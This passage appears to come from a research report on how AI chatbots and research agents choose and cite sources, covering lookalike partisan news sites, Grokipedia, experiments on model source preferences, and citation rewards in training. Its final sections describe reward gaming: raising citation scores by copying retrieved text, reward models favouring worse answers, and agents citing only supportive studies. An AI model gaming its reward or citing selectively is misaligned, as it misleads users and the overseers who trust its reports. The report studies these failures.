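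ChatGPT had the highest rate, at 70.8%, and Grok the lowest, at 29.2%. If each chatbot gave the same number of answers, those rates are 17 and 7 out of 24, so the order of the chatbots in between means little. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period.

NewsGuard built its prompts around these sites, so the 48.2% does not measure how likely a voter is to come across one. NewsGuard also had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Neither point easily explains why almost none of the answers citing these sites identified who was behind the page.

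Novaknown describes two of the sites, the Alaska Independent and the Alaska Navigator. American Independent Media ran the first, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind the second. The Juneau Independent, a real local publication with a similar name, revealed these connections when it investigated the sites. A rater who relied on names would have had trouble telling it apart from the sites it investigated.

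A second test, with different sites, gave a similar result for ChatGPT. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) examined 37 linked websites that mostly promoted Democrats, ten of which posed as local news outlets. One of the ten, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate for Congress. NPR could not find out who ran the sites, and the Democrats' House campaign committee denied involvement.

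NPR's reporters asked ChatGPT and Gemini 37 questions about ten congressional races. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, often alongside better sources such as the election reference site Ballotpedia. Gemini never cited it, though it declined to answer seven questions. In NewsGuard's test, however, Gemini cited partisan lookalikes in 41.7% of its answers. NPR asked each question only once, and chatbots can answer the same question differently. When the reporters asked ChatGPT about five city council candidates in Michigan, it cited a site from the network every time. Few journalists cover such races, so searches find few other sources.

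Ordinary search engines have this problem too. NPR and NewsGuard compared them with chatbots for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The chatbots failed less often, and AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search results did.

Someone registered all 37 sites on 15 September, and ChatGPT was citing them by late October. Journalists who review outlets one at a time would struggle to keep up. A lay panel might distrust an unfamiliar name like the Kalamazoo Beacon, but it would probably distrust the Juneau Independent as well. A rater who read the cited article could find that it supported the answer and linked to voting records and mainstream news reports, but she would not see what the site had left out about the other candidates.

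### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considers politically biased. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the articles. Readers can suggest corrections but can't edit the text themselves.

Other companies' chatbots soon began to cite Grokipedia. The Guardian's *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk's Grokipedia as source, tests reveal* reported in January 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had cited it nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions. The subjects included Iranian institutions and the historian Sir Richard Evans, and ChatGPT repeated details about Evans that the newspaper had already shown to be false. ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia when reporters directly asked it to repeat well-known falsehoods. Anthropic's Claude had also cited Grokipedia, on subjects including Scottish ales.

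OpenAI told The Guardian that its search aims to draw on a broad range of sources and viewpoints. xAI replied "Legacy media lies", which does not address the errors about Evans. The nine citations show that this can happen, but not how often, because the test was small and the model is no longer current.

*What Did Elon Change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia and found that much of it derived closely from Wikipedia, though articles about elected officials and controversial topics differed more than others. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, including dozens of citations to the conspiracy site Infowars and the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront.

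This measures the quality of Grokipedia's references, not its accuracy. Wikipedia's list is also arguably not a neutral standard for judging a rival, which is of some concern for outlets near the middle of the list but hardly for Stormfront. Triedman and Mantzarlis also used ratings from outside scholars, which gave similar results.

Grokipedia is hard for raters to judge because it looks like an encyclopedia. An answer that cites both Grokipedia and Wikipedia has only one source if the Grokipedia text derives from Wikipedia. Text that departs from Wikipedia may have been checked only by a model.

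### What the developer records

A developer has to decide how raters should treat disputed sources. Suppose two answers are identical except that one cites outlet A and the other cites outlet B, and 60 out of 100 raters, given no guidance on the outlets, prefer the answer that cites outlet A.

If the developer adopts a list that calls B unreliable and tells raters to follow it, all 100 will choose A. The data become consistent and cheap to collect, and raters no longer need to know anything about either outlet. But the data no longer show that 40 raters disagreed. If the list is wrong about B, every comparison involving B contains the same error, and collecting more comparisons won't reveal it.

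If the developer lets raters decide, the data record their disagreement. Under the formula that reward models use, if 60% of raters prefer A to B, A scores about 0.41 points higher. If the developer hired raters with different politics, and only 40% of them preferred A, B would lead by the same amount. The sources the model favours would therefore depend on which raters were hired. Pennycook and Rand's method of weighting political groups equally would reduce this problem, provided the developer knew the raters' politics. Optimisation can still erase the minority's view, because a system that picks the highest-scoring of several answers will choose A every time on a lead of 0.41, other things being equal.

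The developer can also record the disagreement and train the model to mention it. Raters would mark the credibility of each source separately, as WebGPT's contractors did, and the developer would keep those marks instead of training only on the final choice. Raters would also compare answers that mention a dispute over a source with answers that leave it out. This preserves the most information, but it costs more and makes answers longer. It can also make a settled question look open, and a reward model might learn to accept any source that comes with a short disclaimer.

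Much of what a reader needs to know is not in dispute, however. A chatbot can mention that One Nation is behind the Alaska Navigator without anyone settling whether NewsGuard is biased. A developer could ask raters to prefer answers that name a publisher's owner when the owner has a stake in the question, without using a credibility score. Someone would still have to identify the owner, which NPR's reporters could not do for the Kalamazoo Beacon.

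## How language models judge a source

A chatbot with web search has to judge sources. It picks a few pages from the search results, and when they disagree, its answer usually follows one of them. Researchers can ask a model to rate a source, or give it conflicting sources and see which one its answer follows. These two methods often give different results, so a model that rates sources well may still use them badly. When researchers write that a model "prefers" a source, they mean only that its output shifts towards that source.

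### What models say about news outlets

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) asked six models to classify 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable. The models received the text of each site's homepage but no definition of reliability. NewsGuard rated 1,188 of the sites reliable and the other 1,098 unreliable.

Each model's verdicts matched NewsGuard's on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. The models did worse on reliable sites. GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32% of them, and Llama 4 Maverick wrongly rejected 35%. Media Bias/Fact Check also rated 916 of the sites, and the models often correctly classified more than 90% of those in its highest and lowest categories. But GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three quarters of its medium-credibility sites unreliable.

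Removing the homepage made surprisingly little difference. When Gemini 1.5 Flash was given only the web address, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) fell from 0.86 to 0.78. GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. Much of the judgement must therefore come from what the models learned about these outlets in training. Media Bias/Fact Check publishes its ratings on the web, so the models may partly be repeating the lists the researchers used to check them. Knowledge from training would not help with a site like the Kalamazoo Beacon, which appeared too recently for most models to have learned about it.

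A model can also decline to rate an outlet. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2024) audited eight models from OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that the larger ones more often refused because they had too little information. Refusing is sensible when the newspaper is obscure, but a search assistant still has to decide whether to cite it.

Loru and colleagues found that, among sites NewsGuard considered reliable, the models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. The researchers attribute this to associations in the training text, where extremist rhetoric and misinformation often appear together, rather than to partisanship. When asked which words on a homepage had determined the verdict, the models repeatedly named "trump", "biden" and "deep state" for unreliable sites. If NewsGuard is too harsh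 on conservative outlets, as its critics claim, the models' true error is probably larger than this comparison shows.

The researchers also had 50 non-experts and a set of programs built on Gemini 2.0 Flash follow the same procedure for judging Italian-language news sites. Each chose five criteria from a list of six, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On the 27 sites that both groups could assess, the Gemini programs rejected every unreliable site but also many reliable ones. The people's verdicts had no meaningful relationship to NewsGuard's. Pennycook and Rand's panel did much better, but that study averaged the ratings of many people and used sources that were easier to tell apart.

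The Gemini programs consistently ranked openness about ownership among the three most important criteria, whereas people often ranked it last. But the programs could read only pages from the site they were judging, so they would have missed the public relations firm behind minimumwage.com.

### The effect of a masthead

Some models read screenshots as well as text, so they can see a publisher's logo. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) made images of six unexciting news articles, on subjects such as transport and public health, with each article appearing under the names of eight outlets in turn. They asked each model whether each image came from a credible, trustworthy news source, and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next word.

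In the main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, changing only the outlet's name moved the score from +6.32 for The New York Times to −4.59 for the National Enquirer. These scores are log-odds, equivalent to probabilities of 99.8% and 1% for "Yes". Showing the real logo without a readable name produced a somewhat smaller range. The model's ranking of the outlets correlated at 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, but with only eight outlets the confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1. The model also made some clear errors, such as giving a positive score to the Daily Mail, which Media Bias/Fact Check rates low.

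Liao and Cao then wrote two versions of each article with the same facts, one well sourced and one with warning signs. The outlet's name had about 1.8 times as much influence as the quality of the sourcing, and models still judged a respected outlet credible when the article under its name had the warning signs. Liao and Cao call this an override of the evidence, which is a little strong, because they had asked whether the *source* was trustworthy, and an outlet's name is very relevant to that. The same influence would be more worrying if the question were whether a particular claim was true.

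Liao and Cao also looked for where in the model this happens. A language model processes its input through a series of layers, so they copied its internal activity from one screenshot into its processing of another, one layer at a time. The copying had almost no effect in roughly the first 60% of the layers, but from layer 19 the verdict on the first screenshot began to carry over to the second. Adjusting the activity around that point reduced the override by 41%, and an instruction in the prompt reduced it further. The researchers do not suggest removing the association altogether, because most of it is warranted.

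### Which evidence moves an answer

In the best-known early experiment on conflicting evidence, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web pages on contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", without naming the publishers, and told it to answer using only that text. They ran each pair in both orders, since models can favour whichever text comes first. A paragraph's win rate was the percentage of these trials in which the model's answer agreed with it.

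They then edited the "yes" paragraphs to see what would change the win rate, and compared each edit with a baseline of adding the sentence "Thanks for reading!" Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective either made no difference or lowered the win rate. Adding a line at the top that said the text was about the question raised it substantially. How relevant a paragraph looked affected the models' judgments much more than the features that impress people, such as the references that the historians liked in the College of Pediatricians' article.

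The models' ratings of how convincing a paragraph was, on a scale from 1 to 5, poorly predicted whether their answers would follow it. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now obsolete. They never saw a web address, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have treated a familiar publisher. Its lasting contribution is the method of testing which paragraph a model's answer follows, instead of relying on the model's own ratings of persuasiveness.

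Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used a similar method to study sources. They invented people, buildings, organisations and other entities so that neither of two conflicting claims was more plausible and the model couldn't already know the answer. Two tables might describe the same person and disagree only about her nationality. They made 7,440 such pairs and attributed the tables to invented sources of four types: government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media accounts.

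The model had to choose between the two values, A and B. The researchers measured its preference for A's source as

P(A when both sources are named) − P(A when neither is named).

If the model gave A a 50% chance without sources and 70% when the table came from a government agency, citing the agency raised the probability by 20 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any preference for the value itself, and presenting every pair in both orders controls for position.

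Across 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, ahead of individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the models favoured both agencies and newspapers over both of the other groups. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Academic titles had only a small effect. When the researchers added "Can't be answered" as an option, most models seldom chose it, although they had no way to tell which table was right.

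This ranking is a reasonable default, though an individual is sometimes the better authority. The researchers used invented sources to exclude what models know about real ones, so their results describe how models treat a type of source but don't measure how well they judge a real one.

### What repetition did

The ranking did not survive repetition. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media accounts in three different ways:

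- Two identical tables came from two different accounts, and a conflicting one came from the agency. The models switched to the accounts, and the average preference moved by 33.9 points.
- Both accounts appeared above a single table, opposite the agency's. The average shift was only 6.2 points, and the models still sided with the agency.
- The same account's table appeared twice. The average shift was 30.0 points, and every model chose the repeated version.

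Adding a second account therefore made little difference unless its table was printed separately, and printing one account's table twice had almost the same effect as adding a second account. Reading the same post twice provides no new evidence about whether it is true, yet the models gave the repetition more weight than the government's name. A longer prompt telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking.

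The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. They made 195 comparisons, covering 15 contrasts between sources in each of 13 models. In 139, the stated preference went in the same direction as the preference in behaviour and was significantly stronger. In 38 it was the reverse. Asking a model about its sources is therefore a fair guide to the direction of its preferences, but it can make the model seem more consistent than it is.

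These models answered without reasoning step by step, and none of them was among the strongest models available in 2026. A more capable model might notice that two tables are identical, but it would have a harder time recognizing that two web articles say the same thing in different words.

### Familiar names in searches and recommendations

A real publisher's reputation can affect how a language model judges its content. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave twelve models pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlets' names attached, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. They ran similar tests with research papers and online shops. Several models had strong, consistent preferences, and the larger models tended to have stronger ones.

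Some of these favourites depended sensibly on the subject. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of the time when attached to papers on health, but 19% when attached to papers on computer vision. Other results are hard to defend. Some models treated an outlet's age differently when the text gave its founding year instead of the number of years since. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its own name, but only 53% under its handle on X. Models generally treat similar-looking names alike, which Khan and colleagues think impersonators could exploit.

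*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve newer search agents, which look for a product, hotel or research paper on a user's behalf. It compared items that met all of the user's requirements with items that missed one. Agents chose the worse item about two thirds of the time when it came from a source they preferred and the better item came from one they disfavoured, but almost never when the sources were swapped. Hiding the source weakened the effect, and giving an item a preferred source's name made agents more likely to choose it.

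Preferring some sources can be reasonable. The name of a medical journal is some evidence that a claim in it is true, especially for a model that can't check the experiment. But a model may apply the same preference to facts for which the source should matter less, such as the number of beds in a hotel.

### The pages that assistants cite

Assistants can cite only what their search tools find, so the preferences they show in laboratory tests don't establish how good their citations are. For *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,996 pages that twelve systems returned for 100 questions. They took twenty questions from each of five existing collections, which covered shopping, research that combines several facts, fact-checking, debates and Quora questions. The systems were eight language models with search, three search tools built for AI, and Google.

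Each page received a score from 1 to 5 on eight measures. Three of them, relevance to the question, factual accuracy and neutrality, concern the page's content and count for more in the overall score. The other five are freshness, openness about ownership, accountability of the author, authority of the domain and clarity of layout.

A language model marked the pages. To check it, two graduate students marked 45 of the pages by hand, and the researchers compared the model's marks with the average of the students' marks. The paper reports that the differences stayed within half a point on every measure, but its table gives average errors of 0.56 for relevance, 0.54 for ownership and 0.91 for freshness. The researchers also used those 45 pages to choose the examples in the model's prompt, so its errors on other pages may be larger.

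GPT-5 came first with 89.1 out of 100, followed by Grok 4.1 Fast with 83.4 and the Gensee search tool with 81.8. Google came seventh with 79.9, and the last system scored 78.3. GPT-5's lead looks substantial, but the lower scores are close enough that a slight bias in the judge could change their order. One of the paper's authors also works for Gensee.

A page with a high score for factual accuracy may still be inaccurate. The judge worked from the text of the page, and its instructions reserved the top mark for verifiable claims with citations, preferably to primary sources. It could recognise some false claims from its training, but it had to assess the others by much the same signs of care that a human rater sees. A machine-written page can easily include those signs.

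Jin and colleagues also connected two DeepSeek models to different search tools. The model without a reasoning step scored 70.1 with Tavily, the weakest tool in the main test, and 76.0 with Gensee. The model with a reasoning step scored 75.8 with Tavily and 74.1 with Gensee. For the model without reasoning, a better search tool helped about as much as adding reasoning did, so an assistant may cite poor pages because of its search tool rather than its judgement.

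### Assistants as fact-checkers

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested four assistants on 100 claims that fact-checkers had already debunked, on health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters. They put each claim to each assistant in six ways, three worded as if from someone who wanted to check the claim and three as if from someone who already believed it. They used the assistants' ordinary websites, as a member of the public would, and classified the cited sites mainly by their Media Bias/Fact Check ratings.

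| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Sources per conversation | Conversations citing disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |

Although the rate was only 2%, GPT-5 cited about 20 sources in each conversation, and roughly one conversation in seven included a disinformation site. Together, the assistants cited about 130 disinformation sources on the war in Ukraine, three quarters of which had ties to Russian propaganda outlets.

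GPT-4o cited non-credible sources more often when the user believed the claim (2.7%, compared with 1.8% for a sceptical user), although the margins of error overlap. Perplexity showed no such increase. GPT-5 switched on its own to a slower "thinking" mode in only 58 of 600 conversations. In those, 85.8% of its sources were credible, compared with 69.8% in the others, but the questions may also have differed, so the extra thinking may not explain the whole gap.

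Vykopal and colleagues also used another language model to judge whether the cited sources supported the factual statements in the answers. The share judged to be supported ranged from 74% for Qwen Chat to 86% for Perplexity. Qwen Chat seldom cited a non-credible source, but when it did, about 60% of the factual statements in the answer were based on such sources. A reader who checked the links would have found that the pages supported the answer.

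The test is easier than it may look, because fact-checkers had already written about every claim in it. The two GPT models cited at least one fact-checking site in about 89% of conversations. They would not have fact-checks to cite for a false claim that had just begun circulating.

GPT-5 had the best sources in SourceBench but the lowest share of credible ones in this study, while Perplexity came tenth in SourceBench and first here. The studies used different questions and different versions of the products. Vykopal and colleagues also rated the publisher, whereas SourceBench scored the individual page, including its relevance and neutrality, so a developer who picked an assistant from either ranking would mostly be accepting that study's definition of quality.

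### Teaching a model to weigh credibility

A developer can tell a model how much to trust each document. In the simplest version, the search system labels each page, for example as "high credibility" or "low credibility", before the model reads it. The labels might come from a reliability list. They give the model information about the publisher that Wan and colleagues' models lacked.

A label taken from a list has the list's faults, and the model may give it too little weight. Khan and colleagues found that telling models to disregard the source was largely ineffective, and Schuster and colleagues had only partial success when they instructed models to weigh credibility. There is no strong reason to expect a label in the prompt to work much better on its own.

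Training can make a model give more weight to the credibility label. *Credibility-aware generation*, which Pan and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a model to use information about credibility when it writes an answer. For the bridge that opened in 1913, a training example might label the town's record as high in credibility and the travel site's article as low, with 1913 as the correct answer. After enough examples on different subjects, the model should follow the labels on new documents as well.

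The method teaches a model to use credibility ratings but doesn't produce them. A model that has learned to follow the ratings well will also follow wrong ones. If the travel site is wrongly rated as highly credible, the training makes the model more likely to answer 1931.

Schuster and colleagues' own remedy needs no ratings. They started with Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and kept an unchanged copy as a "teacher" while they trained a "student". The teacher saw each conflict without repetition. The student saw it both with and without, and training pushed its answers towards the teacher's by minimising

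0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The first term keeps the student's original preferences, and the second penalises it for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

Together with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a government source was set against a table with no source, and the student model kept 72.5% of the teacher's original preference for the government. The training worked for government and social media sources even though it had used only newspapers and individuals. But the student also learns the teacher's preferences among sources, including mistaken ones. The researchers acknowledge that deleting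 duplicates would have solved the problem in their experiment. Deletion is harder on the web, where copies are often reworded, and they don't know whether the training would work there.

A system can also estimate reliability from how well sources agree with one another, with no list at all. One simple procedure has three steps:

1. Treat all sources as equal and take the majority answer to each question.
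2. Score each source by how often it agreed with the majority.
3. Answer each question again, counting each source's vote in proportion to its score, and repeat until the scores settle.

Suppose site A has agreed with the majority on 90% of past questions, and sites B and C on 40% each. If A now gives 1913 for the bridge while B and C give 1931, weighting each site's vote by its past agreement favors 1913 by 0.9 to 0.8, even though A is outnumbered. This weighting is useful when most sources are usually right and make their mistakes independently.

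The procedure goes badly wrong when sources copy each other. If three of five sites publish the same text, they form the majority on every question and earn perfect scores, while the other two lose points each time they disagree with the copies. If those two end up with 0.7 each, the copies win the next conflict by 3 to 1.4, so the procedure has rewarded copying instead of reliability. It also needs sources that cover the same questions, so it is little help with a site as narrow as the Kalamazoo Beacon.

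Song and colleagues tried to address the causes of source preference. Agents sometimes fell back on preconceptions about a source when an item's description lacked information, and they relied on the source less when given the missing details or a prompt that countered those preconceptions. These results are more encouraging than Khan and colleagues', perhaps because the prompt challenged particular assumptions instead of telling the model to ignore the source. Missing details are easier to supply for a hotel, where someone can look them up, than for a news report whose truth nobody has yet established.

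They also found that training can create the preference. If training rewards a model for choosing better items, and the better items usually come from one source, the model can learn to choose that source instead of checking the items.

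## How source quality enters the training reward

The pages that a trained model cites depend partly on what its reward measures, and a simple formula shows how.

### Choosing the best-looking page

Suppose a rater, or a reward model that imitates her, scores an answer by the page it cites:

R = a × S + b × C.

S is citation support, which is 1 if the page says what the answer claims and 0 if it does not. C is the page's apparent credibility, and a and b are weights. Apparent credibility is the page's true quality, Q, plus the rater's error, E:

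C = Q + E.

E is positive when a page looks better than it is, as the American College of Pediatricians' article did to most of the students in the Stanford study. It is negative for a good local newspaper with an ugly website. WebGPT's reward model learned what mattered from the contractors' final choices, so its developers never set a or b themselves.

On a popular question, a search may find dozens of pages that contain the answer's claim. They all have S = 1, so the only way to raise the reward is to cite a page with a higher C. Suppose there are 64 such pages, and Q and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. C then has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 64 draws is on average about 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, so the page with the highest C appears to be about 2.34 × √2 ≈ 3.3 points better than the average page.

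Since Q and E vary equally, each accounts for half of that lead on average. The chosen page's true quality is about 1.66 points above average, and the rater overrates it by another 1.66. The page with the highest true quality would have been 2.34 points above average.

Selection still helps in this example. Choosing from only four pages would have gained 0.73 points of quality, though the rater would also have overrated the chosen page by 0.73 points. This overrating grows with the number of pages to choose from.

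The more raters' errors vary, the more of a page's apparent lead is due to error. On average, true quality (Q) accounts for Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)) of the lead, where E is the raters' error. If the standard deviation of Q is 1 and that of E is 2 instead of 1, true quality's share falls from a half to a fifth, and a page that looks 5.2 points better than average is only about 1 point better.

The most doubtful assumption is that quality and error are independent. A publisher with little to say may work hard on looking trustworthy, which makes E higher where Q is low. If E has a standard deviation of 2 and its correlation with Q is −0.5, the best-looking of the 64 pages is, on average, no better than one picked at random. With a stronger negative correlation, it is worse on average than a random pick.

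### GopherCite

DeepMind's GopherCite chose from up to 64 candidates in this way, though the candidates were whole answers instead of pages. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes the 280-billion-parameter model, which backed each answer with a word-for-word quote from a web page. GopherCite is long obsolete, but the paper is unusually clear about what the model's reward left out.

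GopherCite sent the user's question to Google Search unchanged and wrote several answers, each based on one of the top results. A reward model then scored the answers, and the user saw the highest-scoring one. To train the reward model, the researchers collected 33,242 comparisons. Raters marked whether each answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation, and whether it was "supported", meaning its quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They had to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false. Then they chose the answer they preferred.

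The raters saw the quote and the page's title, but not the rest of the page. The researchers also withheld the rest from the reward model, because they wanted it to judge from the same evidence as a person. Unlike WebGPT's contractors, the raters did not answer a separate question about whether the source was trustworthy. Menick and colleagues write that the system treats its sources as trustworthy and passes documents to the model wherever they come from. In the formula above, b was close to zero, apart from any influence the title had on raters.

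The system did well by its own standard, which was that raters find an answer both plausible and supported. On 115 factual questions, the best version's answers met this standard 80% of the time, compared with 83.5% for answers and evidence that people had selected. Choosing among candidates added about 30 points, since the same model's first answer met the standard 50.4% of the time. On 121 questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", the best of 16 answers met it 67% of the time, up from 46% for the first answer. When the system declined to answer the third of questions on which the reward model was least confident, the rates rose to about 90% on the factual questions and 80% on the "Explain Like I'm Five" questions.

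On the "Explain Like I'm Five" questions, however, the version trained with reinforcement learning gave plausible answers less often as the number of candidates grew, so the reward model was sometimes ranking worse answers above better ones.

The gap was much larger on TruthfulQA, whose questions about misconceptions had also been difficult for WebGPT. Raters who saw the quotes judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. When raters saw the same answers without the quotes, next to a list of correct and incorrect answers, they judged only 22.2% both truthful and informative.

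GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It answered "burn them" when asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as plausible and supported. Both pages were accurate, but a slogan and a novel's plot are not evidence about real drinks or real firemen, so a better list of trusted websites would not have helped.

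The raters' comments suggest that they knew such claims were not literally true, so clearer instructions might have prevented some of these ratings. The required quote was a harder problem, because hardly anyone publishes a page saying that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, and a truthful answer therefore had nothing to quote. Many articles debunk the idea that we use only a tenth of our brains, and GopherCite answered that question correctly.

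Citations did not make the model worse overall on this test. The original Gopher model, which gave no quotes, scored 21.2% on the combined measure. Its answers were more often truthful (31.0%, compared with 22.4% for the model with citations) but also more often uninformative.

### How research agents earn their reward

A *research agent* is a language model that searches repeatedly, reads what it finds and writes a long answer with citations. Human raters would need a long time to check one of these answers, so developers often use another language model, the *judge*, to grade them during training. In two published recipes, the judges read the following:

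| Judge | What it reads | Does it open the cited page? | Does source quality earn reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge in *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) | The question, the answer and one criterion | No | Only if a criterion asks for it |
| Citation judge in the same recipe | A claim and the retrieved text cited for it | No | No |
| Judge in *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) | A list of facts, the answer, and text the agent collected from the pages it cites | No | Only indirectly, through the correct answer |

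DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter agent that answers open-ended questions, such as a request to survey the research on a treatment. These questions have no single correct answer, so Shao and colleagues grade each response against a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. Before training, a language model searches the web or a database of papers for each question and writes criteria based on the results. During training, the language model compares several of the agent's responses and adds criteria that distinguish the better ones. The system then keeps the added criteria on which the responses' scores differ most.

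This method lets a bad page affect the reward even if the agent never cites it. If the top search results all give 1931 for the bridge that opened in 1913, a criterion may require the answer to say 1931, and the correct answer will lose marks. Shao and colleagues checked their criteria. About half of the search-based criteria made specific factual claims, and a language model with web access gave these a factuality score of 0.97 for the initial criteria and 1.00 for those added during training. These scores are reassuring, but the model was searching the same web and was instructed not to lower the score for claims it could not verify.

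A smaller part of the reward is for citations:

citation reward = 0.6 × F + 0.4 × V.

V is the share of citations that point to text the agent retrieved. For F, the judge gives each claim a support score of 1, 0.5 or 0 and a relevance score of 1 or 0. The claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two, and F is the average over all claims. Suppose an answer makes three claims, one fully supported, one partly supported and one whose citation is irrelevant. Their scores are 1, 0.67 and 0, so F is 0.56. If all three citations point to retrieved text, V is 1 and the reward is 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 × 1 ≈ 0.73.

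This formula doesn't include the publisher, so a claim receives the same reward whether its supporting text comes from a medical journal, a content farm or an article the model itself wrote.

The support score can even favour the worse page. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) combines support and format with the same weights, and its instructions to the judge describe a fully supported statement as "almost identical" to the cited text. Suppose an agent writes that coffee prevents strokes. Citing a blog that says exactly this earns full marks, while citing a study that found fewer strokes among coffee drinkers might earn half. The agent could also get full marks by softening its claim to match the study, so the reward doesn't force it to exaggerate. Shao and colleagues note that a model can similarly raise its citation score by copying retrieved text word for word, and that a criterion added during training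 can penalise this.

DR Tulu may still have learned to prefer good sources in other ways. Before reinforcement learning, it learned to imitate research sessions by GPT-5, which was instructed to prefer authoritative sources such as peer-reviewed papers. It also had a separate tool for searching academic papers, which accounted for 90% of its tool use on one set of scientific questions. But the citation reward does nothing to maintain any preference it learned from GPT-5.

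Shao and colleagues tested the citation reward by taking a model trained with it for 650 steps and continuing the training with and without it. After another 650 steps, the average score on four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. On the benchmark that includes citation quality in its score, the results were 86.4 with the reward and 86.7 without it. The reward had therefore stopped being useful by that stage, although the model may have already learned most of what it could from the reward in the first 650 steps. The benchmarks measured citation support and the content of answers, not whether the sources were credible.

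Zhang and colleagues instead trained their agents on artificial puzzles with short, known answers. A puzzle might ask for the birthplace of the engineer who designed the bridge that replaced a certain ferry. To solve it, the agent has to identify the bridge and then the engineer. The judge checks that the answer names both, that text from the cited pages supports each fact, and that the facts form a chain leading to the final answer. It considers at most 20 cited URLs, so the agent can't gain by citing everything. People who reviewed 164 of the judge's decisions about facts agreed with 95.1% of them.

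The agent's reward is

reward = 0.7 × K + 0.3 × K × G,

where K is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. G is the share of facts that pass the checks, divided by the highest share in any attempt at that question. A wrong answer earns nothing however well the agent supports it, a correct answer without evidence earns 0.7, and a correct answer with the best evidence earns 1.

Zhang and colleagues tried several versions of this reward on a 4-billion-parameter model. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require difficult searches, and on its Chinese counterpart.

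| Reward | BrowseComp | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 14.7 | 17.5 |
| Correct answer, plus evidence if the answer is correct | 17.5 | 24.7 |
| The same, without the check that facts form a chain | 15.1 | 20.8 |
| Correct answer, plus evidence even if the answer is wrong | 13.3 | 14.0 |

Rewarding evidence helped when the answer also had to be correct, but when wrong answers could earn the reward too, the model did worse than with no evidence reward. Zhang and colleagues explain that if few attempts at a question succeed, a well-cited wrong answer can score above the average, so training reinforces it. The experiment used one small model and one training set, but the result is a good reason not to reward evidence without also requiring a correct answer.

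Rewarding an agent partly for correct answers also indirectly rewards it for using good sources, because bad ones often lead to wrong answers. This does not help when a good page and a bad page give the same answer. It also requires the developer to know the answer beforehand, which is seldom possible for the open-ended questions people ask research agents.

Two other recipes use different citation rewards, neither of which rates publishers. *Dr.Credit* (2026) bases 15% of the total reward on citations, with 6% for references that point to real retrieved evidence and only 9% for whether the sources support the claims. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) rewards an agent if the documents it cites contain every step needed to reach the answer, and penalizes irrelevant citations.

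These recipes come from published research, and the companies behind the largest chat assistants may use different rewards. To reward source quality directly, a developer could have a model score each cited page, as SourceBench did. This would set b above zero but bring back the problem of the 64 pages, because training would favour whatever pages the scoring model overrates.

### Pages the model reads but does not cite

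A judge that reads only the cited text can't tell what the agent left out. Suppose an agent reads ten studies of a food supplement, of which three found a benefit and seven found none. It writes that the supplement works and cites only the three that found a benefit. Every citation is real and supports the claim, so a judge that opens all three will find nothing wrong.

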